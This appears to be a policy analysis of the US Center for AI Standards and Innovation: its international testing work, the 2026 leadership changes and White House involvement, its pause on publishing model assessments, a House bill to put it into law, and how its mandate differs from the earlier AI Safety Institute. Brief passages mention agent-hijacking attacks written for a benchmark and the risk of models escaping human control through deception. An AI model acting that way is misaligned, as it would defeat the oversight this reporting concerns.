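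American pressure may not be the only reason for the new name, since at least two influential members were already moving away from the word "safety". Lutnick had dropped it from CAISI's name six months before, and the British had replaced it with "security" in the name of their institute.

The network's subject narrowed along with its name. In 2024 members agreed on a shared basis for assessing risks. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026 after the San Diego talks, lists as an open question whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how harm could occur. But members agreed on eight points of good practice, such as stating an evaluation's purpose in advance, reporting uncertainty and publishing enough detail for others to repeat the work.

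The network's members planned to meet again that month at the India AI Impact Summit to compare lessons and set priorities. NIST said beforehand that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, including at the summit. But UK AISI's later account of the network's year doesn't mention the meeting, and neither agency has published a list of who attended.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). UK AISI's account lists the United States as a member but doesn't specify which members attended. The guidance is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. One rule, which would have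 helped with Llama, is that evaluators should always score answers in the same way but may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the best it can do. Evaluators should also check automatic grading against human judgments on a sample of answers.

Much of the network's text builds on CAISI's draft benchmark guide, NIST AI 800-2, which is the source of its principles for designing a test. The network may have to revise the text if NIST changes the guide in the final version.

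### Work with the British institute

CAISI's closest foreign partner is UK AISI, and their joint work has been more ambitious than the network's. The two institutes tested o1 before its release, wrote new hijacking attacks for AgentDojo, and looked for flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in 2025. In 2026 they collaborated on the study of the public red-teaming competition and the assessment of Kimi K3. They could do this partly because both had agreements with American developers, whereas the network's joint tests mostly used open-weight models.

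The two institutes' published work has moved toward open-weight models as well. They published a detailed report on o1 in December 2024 and don't appear to have published another like it on an unreleased American model since. Their latest joint assessment, in July 2026, was of Kimi K3. Sam Altman's remark in September about the safety institutes suggests that private cooperation on American models may well have continued.

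CAISI's partnership with UK AISI could become harder if more developers follow Anthropic, which withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, or if the unpublished framework under the June executive order restricts sharing models with foreign governments. In either case, the two institutes could still compare methods and test Chinese models together, but they would have fewer chances to check each other's results on the models that worry both governments most.

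CAISI doesn't seem to have published comparable work with any other single country. Singapore comes closest, through the Llama test.

### Staying for the measurement, or giving up the lead?

| Date and place | Event | American part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, San Francisco | Launch and Llama test | Host, chair, one of three test leaders |
| February 2025, Paris | Language and hacking tests | Input and analysis on hacking |
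| July 2025, Vancouver | Directors' meeting and agent test | At the meeting, not listed in the test |
| December 2025, San Diego | New name, British coordinator | Host |
| February 2026, India | Planned meeting at the summit | CAISI announced that it would take part |
| July 2026, Seoul | First guidance document | Member; its draft guide was a main source |

The record only partly supports the sympathetic reading that the United States has stayed for the measurement and left governance aside. The guidance document fits that reading, and so does the San Diego meeting, which was about how to run automated evaluations. But CAISI took no part in the agent test, even though the test was purely about method and the organizers hid the names of the models. Nor has CAISI really left governance aside, since it was told to oppose burdensome regulation abroad, which is a position on governance. NIST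 has repeated a version of that position in the network's own business.

Critics could say instead that the United States has given up the lead. It ran one joint test, commented on a later one and then missed another, and it no longer chairs the network. In 2026, members wrote a series of posts on open questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists Canada's institute, the EU, France and Singapore as contributors, but not the United States. Canada's institute argued in its post for openness about evaluations, except for dangerous details. CAISI stopped publishing its research the same year.

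The United States has lost less influence than Britain's role as the network's coordinator suggests, because the members built their guidance on an American draft. A testing company in Nairobi or Tokyo that follows the guidance will be using methods that CAISI helped to write. However, the guidance covers the easier part of the field. It leaves out agents, which the members want to work on next, as well as safeguards and the interpretation of results.

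CAISI's absence from the agent test may also have had practical causes. Members prepared the test in the first half of 2025, when the center's survival was in doubt. CAISI also has far less money than the British institute, and checking hundreds of transcripts by hand takes staff. If these were the reasons, CAISI should be able to join the next joint test now that its position within NIST is settled. The network hasn't reported a joint test since July 2025.

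### The dialogue with China

CAISI has no announced part in the AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026. It can't gain one through the network, because China isn't a member. The Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate Chinese models but gave it no role in talks with Beijing.

CAISI could still be useful if the dialogue with China turned to technical questions, such as agreeing on how to describe a dangerous capability. The Llama test showed that even friendly teams can get widely different results when they measure the same model with the same benchmark. CAISI's staff also know the Chinese models well from testing them. But that work would make the center's presence at the talks uncomfortable, since it scores those models for Communist Party propaganda and calls China an adversary. Officials could avoid this by having CAISI advise the American delegation privately.

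## Who directs the center, and why did it stop publishing in 2026?

CAISI lost two directors between April and the autumn of 2026, and the director of NIST is now its acting director. White House officials have become more involved in its affairs, though most public information about this comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from 8 November. A Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times covers events up to June, and CNA relayed an October report by the news site The Information.

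| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | A new director starts and leaves within days | Associated Press, citing nobody; Hindustan Times, citing unnamed people |
| About April | Lutnick invites Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage CAISI | CNA, citing an unnamed Commerce official |
| June | Cairncross and others tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Hindustan Times, citing unnamed people |
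| July or later | The second director resigns, and NIST's director becomes acting head | Associated Press, citing nobody |
| 12 October | The White House plans to take in three senior CAISI officials | CNA, citing an unnamed White House official |
| 8 November | CAISI officials have a request to report informally to a White House office | Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials |
| 19 November | Cairncross leaves his post | A White House official, to CBS News |

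### Two directors in a few months

The Journal described the April director only as a former Anthropic researcher. The Associated Press reported that the administration fired him. The Journal's sources said that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a security risk the month before.

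He would have been testing his former employer's models, which is an ordinary objection to such an appointment, but neither account gives that as the reason. The same objection would rule out many of the people best qualified for the job. The Action Plan lists CAISI among the agencies that should recruit leading AI researchers, and anyone considering an offer now has to take the April episode into account.

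The Associated Press does not name the second director, but he was almost certainly Chris Fall, whom Transformer identified as the center's head in July. He therefore resigned in July or later, probably by early autumn, since he lasted only "a few months". No reason for his resignation has become public. NIST's director, who took over, also runs the rest of NIST and so has less time to argue CAISI's case in Washington than a full-time head would.

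### The White House moves closer

White House involvement may have begun at the Commerce Department's request. According to CNA, Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross came six months before the October report, at about the time the first director left. Under the October plan, the three CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to the White House.

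Both officials gave accounts that favor their own side. The Commerce official said Lutnick offered to cooperate, while the White House official blamed Lutnick's department. The invitation and the friction may both be real, but neither account is good evidence of why the White House wanted more control.

Four weeks later, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which CAISI's officials were to report "informally" to a White House office that the article does not identify. This may have been a first step in the October plan or a substitute for it.

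An informal reporting line can still matter a lot. Suppose CAISI's testers find that a new Chinese model is better than any American one at spotting flaws in banking software. Formally, NIST's director decides whether to publish the finding, and Lutnick can overrule the director. But if a White House aide phones and suggests waiting, the staff will probably wait, and a congressional committee may have no written order to request.

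In early October Trump also put a new group in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who is also the administration's "AI czar";
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
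- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

None of them comes from the Commerce Department. Trump said the force would report to him and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff at the time. If it starts giving CAISI instructions, the center will have to satisfy it as well as Lutnick, NIST's director and the two White House officials.

Cairncross, one of those two officials, left on 19 November after a week of failures in Microsoft's services, air traffic control and banks. RedState's *Resigned or Fired?* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of his departure. In one, he resigned because he did not want to serve two more years. In the other, he was fired over his cybersecurity credentials, and Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had already found a replacement. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time* reports that Cairncross had no cybersecurity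 experience when he took the post.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is taking over. Nobody has reported whether she will also take on her predecessor's role at CAISI. If she does, one of the center's two White House managers will have come directly from the Defense Department, whose NSA already makes the main decision under the June executive order on pre-release testing. Only the other manager, Kratsios, would have a longer connection to the center.

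### From CAISI to CAISSI

The new name followed Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence", or SI. According to ExecutiveGov, the order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST staff last edited the agency's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026, which shows how quickly they complied.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name rearranges the words of the old one, presumably to keep the initials similar. Only replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

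The change can mislead readers who know the older meaning of "superintelligence", an AI far more capable than any human. CAISI still tests the same kinds of models as before. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines "SI agent" so broadly that the term would cover a landlord's AI assistant that books plumbers.

The center's duties did not change either. Its NIST web page lists the six functions Lutnick gave it in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In late November the page still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 under the old name.

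### What stopped, and when

About a week after Trump signed the June executive order, the Journal reported that the center had been told to stop publishing while agencies carried out the order. The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted model testing to put more weight on security. Some officials took the pause in publishing as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over that testing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the administration was "working closely together".

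CAISI nevertheless published two model assessments the next month. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). On 23 July it published an assessment of Kimi K3, done jointly with UK AISI. The instruction may have exempted Chinese models, or somebody may have relaxed it.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | CAISI alone |
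| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability | CAISI and UK AISI |
| October | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark | Scale AI, under its agreement with CAISI |
| 16 October | Ten practices for incidents in training and evaluation | CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| 2 November | Report on a May workshop about AI incidents | NIST |

The Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the last time CAISI published findings about a named model. The Associated Press's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore fair for model assessments but not for its other work. The October practices are general advice and don't describe what any particular model can do. The tenth practice calls for developers to share information about incidents publicly.

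NIST as a whole has also kept publishing on AI. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 attendees from government, industry and universities. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse and malfunction, and it identifies future work such as updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cyber incidents.

CAISI published no model evaluations in the four months between its Kimi K3 assessment and late November. That gap alone is weak evidence of a policy, because CAISI had also published none for at least four months between its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The later gap looks like a policy because of the reported instruction.

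### Possible reasons for the silence

The reason given in June doesn't fit the dates well. If CAISI had to stay silent only while agencies carried out the order, it should have published nothing in July and resumed after the testing framework was finished at the start of August. Instead, it published in July and stopped after the framework was finished.

Other causes probably contributed. Fall's resignation removed the person who would normally have pressed for a report's release, and the Associated Press notes that other people have left too. CNA also reported that CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. If so, that work may be taking up the small staff's time, and its results stay private.

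CAISI may also have stopped publishing out of a deliberate preference for secrecy. As a civilian body, it could share its findings with the public and outside researchers, but analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. The public record doesn't show which of these causes mattered most.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press (AP). At most five or six weeks had passed since the Kimi K3 assessment, so they were probably reacting to news of the June instruction as much as to the lack of new reports. The AP article doesn't name the members or mention a reply, and no answer appears to have become public. When the AP asked the White House about the center in November, it received a statement about the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned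 from his science and technology advisers.

### Control or influence?

Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that White House officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects that by appointing Clayton and Michael, the administration treats model safety as a national security matter for the executive to settle in secret. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The force includes Ferguson, whose commission protects consumers, but his inclusion doesn't resolve Toh's objection to secrecy.

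So far there is evidence that officials limited CAISI's publishing, but no report that any official changed its results. An administration that wanted only flattering results is unlikely to have welcomed the center's 2026 findings on DeepSeek's costs or GLM-5.2's abilities, and the GLM-5.2 report came out after Cairncross had reportedly intervened.

Withholding a report can still do much of the same damage. An accurate test doesn't help a hospital choose between two open-weight models if the hospital can't read the results. Publishing only some results would be worse than publishing none, because readers would assume the published ones were typical. If CAISI resumes publishing, it would help if it also listed every model it tested, including those whose results it keeps secret.

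The argument for keeping the center close to the White House is that the White House makes the decisions and can easily ignore testers who are far from it. Supporters told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's record gives them some support. In June, the directive on AI in the national security agencies left CAISI out, and the export-control bureau forced Anthropic's models off the market with little input from the center. A director with regular access to Kratsios might have taken part in both decisions.

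The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues more fully for access, proposing an enlarged center whose director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council. The director could put warnings into the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior officials. If testers discovered that a released model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, they would have a direct route to the people who could act.

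This proposal looks at odds with Siegel Singh's worry, which the same organization published, but it would set out the director's access in law, keep the center in the Commerce Department, and require annual reports to Congress and a review by congressional auditors after three years. The November 2026 reporting line had none of these protections. An adviser with a legal right to speak to the President is in a much stronger position than one who reports informally to a presidential aide, because the aide can cut off contact.

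The promise of money is weaker, because Congress sets the center's budget. The White House can only propose an amount each year, though it would probably propose more for a center with allies there.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asks what role government testing still has when companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside auditors. Classified testing is the obvious answer, but the government is least likely to publish those results, so the public would struggle to judge a center that did nothing else.

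### The bill to put CAISI into law

Because the center exists on the Commerce Secretary's authority, a secretary could close it or reassign its work. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, about two weeks after the reported order to stop publishing.

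The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security" and keeping the same initials. The September order on vocabulary covers only non-statutory documents, so if the bill passed, the center's legal name would probably contain "AI" again.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, twice the $10 million maximum that Congress appropriated for 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both, saying that the right numbers would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher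 figure but didn't want it to endanger the bill.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that its enlarged center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Obernolte's $100 million falls within that range, while the figure in the bill is less than a third of the minimum.

The bill the committee voted on would establish the center in law, but Roll Call does not list the functions it would fix. Two provisions would matter most after the events of 2026. A duty to publish assessments, with an exception for dangerous details, would force officials to justify each report they withheld. A fixed term for the director, or a rule that the administration must explain a dismissal to Congress, would make it harder to repeat what happened in April. Without provisions like these, the White House could still control the center much as it reportedly does now.

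Other bills the committee approved that day would give related work to NIST as a whole, including a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems. Obernolte is also drafting a broader AI bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would give the center legal status, set safety rules for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. The bill could be a second way to write the center into law, but it would tie an idea the committee backed unanimously to a much more contentious one.

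The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by late November. It will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Obernolte would then have to introduce it again.

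## How does the mandate differ from that of the AI Safety Institute?

The AI Safety Institute worked from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and its own strategic vision of May 2024. CAISI still does the institute's core work of testing models for dangerous abilities, but it now tests Chinese models too, and the duties that Biden placed on AI companies are gone.

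### What the order of 2023 asked for

Biden gave the technical tasks to NIST, through the Commerce Secretary. NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for building safe AI systems and for red-teaming them. By the same date it had to adapt two of its existing frameworks to generative AI and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Other tasks had little to do with testing frontier models:

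- NIST was to work with companies that sell synthetic DNA on ways to screen their orders for dangerous sequences.
- It was to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that shared data about a group reveals little about any one member.
- It was to develop tools to help agencies protect people's rights and safety when they use AI.
- The Commerce Department was to report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content, and to keep AI from producing sexual images of children or of real people without their consent.
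- The department was also to lead a plan for promoting AI standards abroad.

The order also placed duties on companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over private industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Secretary require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could help non-experts get weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. The reports would cover a company's training plans, how it protected the model's parameters, and the results of its red-team tests. Once NIST had written guidance on such tests, the reported results would have to be based on it.

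Until the department set its own conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size would need at least a million seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the general threshold. A company could use these thresholds to work out in advance whether it had to report, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

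### The strategic vision of May 2024

According to NIST, the institute based its strategic vision on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support cooperation on safety, including with institutes abroad. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, argued in a Commerce Department release that "safety fosters innovation". She also wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

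Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The institute continued without the order for four and a half months before Lutnick turned it into CAISI.

### The two mandates by function

In the table, "dropped" means that neither Lutnick's list nor the Action Plan repeats the task.

| Function | Continued | Added | Dropped | Only renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
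| Testing before release | Voluntary agreements, first signed in August 2024 | Agreements with three more companies in May 2026 | Companies' duty to report their own red-team results | The unit that does the testing |
| Guidance for developers | Voluntary guidelines in the NIST AI 800 series | Work on AI agents and, in October 2026, on incidents | Fate of the draft on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, not established | Nothing |
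| Biological, chemical and cyber risk | Joint work with other agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce | Explosives, in the Plan's list of weapons | NIST's work on screening DNA orders | The taskforce's chair |
| Societal harms | NIST's evaluation of deepfake detectors | Tests for Chinese state censorship | Privacy guidelines; tools to protect rights when agencies use AI | Nothing |
| Foreign models | Nothing | Five published evaluations of Chinese models | Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers who train large models | Nothing |
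| Help to industry | Joint research and a consortium of companies | A single point of contact; studies of productivity | Nothing found | Nothing, since the renamed consortium also has a new scope |
| International work | Membership of the network of institutes; work on standards | Opposition to burdensome foreign regulation | A playbook on AI in developing countries | Nothing, since the renamed network also has a narrower subject |
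| Legal basis | No law establishing the center | Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan | Executive Order 14110 and its deadlines | The center itself |

Government testing before release depends on the companies' consent, as it did under Biden. Biden's order also required companies to report the results of their own tests, but Trump removed that requirement.

The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. But Biden's rules required a company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations to report to the government before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous. Under the 2026 order, the company can choose whether to request an assessment, which covers only the model's hacking ability.

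The two mandates overlap most clearly on weapons and hacking. The institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. NIST listed radiological, nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects. Lutnick's examples of risks for CAISI to test were narrower, but the Plan's longer list mostly returned to what the taskforce already covered.

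Biden's definition included the danger of a model evading human control, but both newer lists of risks to evaluate leave it out. The Plan has a research program on AI control, but DARPA leads it. The October 2026 incident practices, which CAISI helped write, address the subject again. According to ExecutiveGov, they include notifying the government, but developers can choose not to.

On synthetic DNA, the Plan is stricter than Biden's order, although NIST lost its part in the work. Under the order, laboratories with federal research money had to buy from suppliers that screened orders, and a supplier's attestation could be enough. The Plan recommends enforcement mechanisms instead. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown's research center CSET, adds that the White House science office would bring government and industry together to share data on malicious customers.

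Most of the societal work that disappeared had belonged to NIST or the Commerce Department as a whole rather than to the institute. The institute's published tests of o1 in 2024 covered hacking, biology and software, not bias or privacy. CAISI has a project on bias, but it concerns "foreign political bias in models", so it would not cover testing whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike.

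CAISI's work for industry goes further than the institute's did. It plans productivity "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. For example, testers might ask forty accountants to prepare the same tax return, give half of them an AI assistant, and compare the times and errors. CAISI also wants to find out which AI systems users prefer in real work. The results could help a company sell its product, whereas the institute's published tests could mainly show a company its product's flaws.

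In Lutnick's list, the Commerce Department also said that CAISI would regularly work with the Bureau of Industry and Security. This is less welcome to companies, since the bureau is the export-control office that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

### The Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, helps organizations find and manage the risks of the AI systems they build or use. The Plan's instruction to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change went to NIST as a whole, not to CAISI.

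The Framework was voluntary under Biden, but his order began a process to make parts of it binding. It told the Homeland Security Secretary to build the Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure within 180 days. White House officials were then to coordinate steps toward making some or all of those guidelines mandatory. A water company that used AI to control its pumps might eventually have had to follow advice that it could otherwise ignore. The White House probably had provisions like this in mind when it wrote in the Action Plan that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI policy documents).

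NIST has started revising its AI Risk Management Framework but does not appear to have finished. In March 2026, NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that the revision was among the Plan's recommendations it was working on. In a note above the text of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), it cites the Plan and announces that a revised version is in progress. It also describes the document as under revision on its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST has kept building on the current version, and on 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile that will provide guidance on applying the Framework to critical infrastructure.

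Deleting a few terms would take little time, so NIST is probably either making broader changes or in no hurry. CSET also points out that the Framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. If so, that part of the instruction would change nothing in the main document, but it could matter more for NIST's companion guide on generative AI, where false content is a more natural subject.

The effect on discrimination depends on how literally NIST reads the instruction, which names diversity, equity and inclusion but not bias. NIST could obey it and still advise a bank to check whether its lending model rejects qualified applicants from one neighborhood more often than from another. It could also decide that such advice is too close to the forbidden subject and drop it. The bank would then have the same duties under civil rights law but lose a standard way of checking that it meets them.

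### The unfinished guide to misuse

The institute's most important unfinished document was NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It addressed the part of Biden's order on assessing and managing the safety of such models. Misuse risk is the danger that someone will use a model to do serious harm, such as making a pathogen or attacking a power grid.

A copy of NIST's progress page from January 2025, kept by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), lists final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards, but only an initial public draft of the misuse guide. That month, Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had instructed NIST to write the guide and would have required companies to report test results based on NIST's guidance. A final version today would therefore be advisory.

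It is unclear whether CAISI has finished, replaced or abandoned the guide. The later documents in the series, NIST AI 800-2 to 800-5, don't settle this, because none is a guide for developers on how to keep their next model from helping someone poison people.

NIST may return to the subject of misuse in a planned update of its guide to handling cyber incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the update may include a separate part on harm from misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This would help a company respond after a customer had used its model to write ransomware. The misuse guide was about managing that risk from the start, so the update would complement it.

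### A new name or a new purpose?

The case for continuity rests on the rows for testing before release and for biological, chemical and cyber risk. The same unit tests models for much the same dangers, with the consent of the same companies and some others, and works with a larger group of agencies. Some of the language is also similar. When the Biden administration announced the taskforce, it promised to maintain American leadership in AI and keep adversaries from misusing American innovation, and both aims would fit in the Action Plan. Bullock thought that giving the government the staff, expertise and powers to guard against such risks should be a bipartisan priority.

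The rows for foreign models and societal harms support the opposite reading, as does the end of the reporting duty. Carvao (2025) argued in July 2025 that the renaming marked a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to a vision that put "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". But a month earlier, the day after Lutnick's announcement, he had seen a continuing commitment to standards, with the emphasis moved from safety to "secure innovation".

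The published evaluations fit the view that the work changed substantially. The institute's main evaluation was of an unreleased American model, while CAISI's five published evaluations all concern Chinese models and include American ones mostly for comparison. But published evaluations are a biased sample, because open-weight models are easier to report on. If most of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 were of American models, its daily work may have changed much less than its published work.

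CAISI's purpose widened to include competition with China and help for industry, but it kept its original work. The wider government moved further from its earlier approach, at least in 2025, when Trump ended AI developers' duty to report to the government and the White House told NIST to edit its AI Risk Management Framework.

By 2026, the administration no longer put speed above all else. It forced Anthropic's models off the market, asked OpenAI to limit a release, and gave the NSA a formal role in judging new models. These decisions put security first, as Biden's order sometimes had, but the administration made them largely without CAISI, which had inherited the institute's work.
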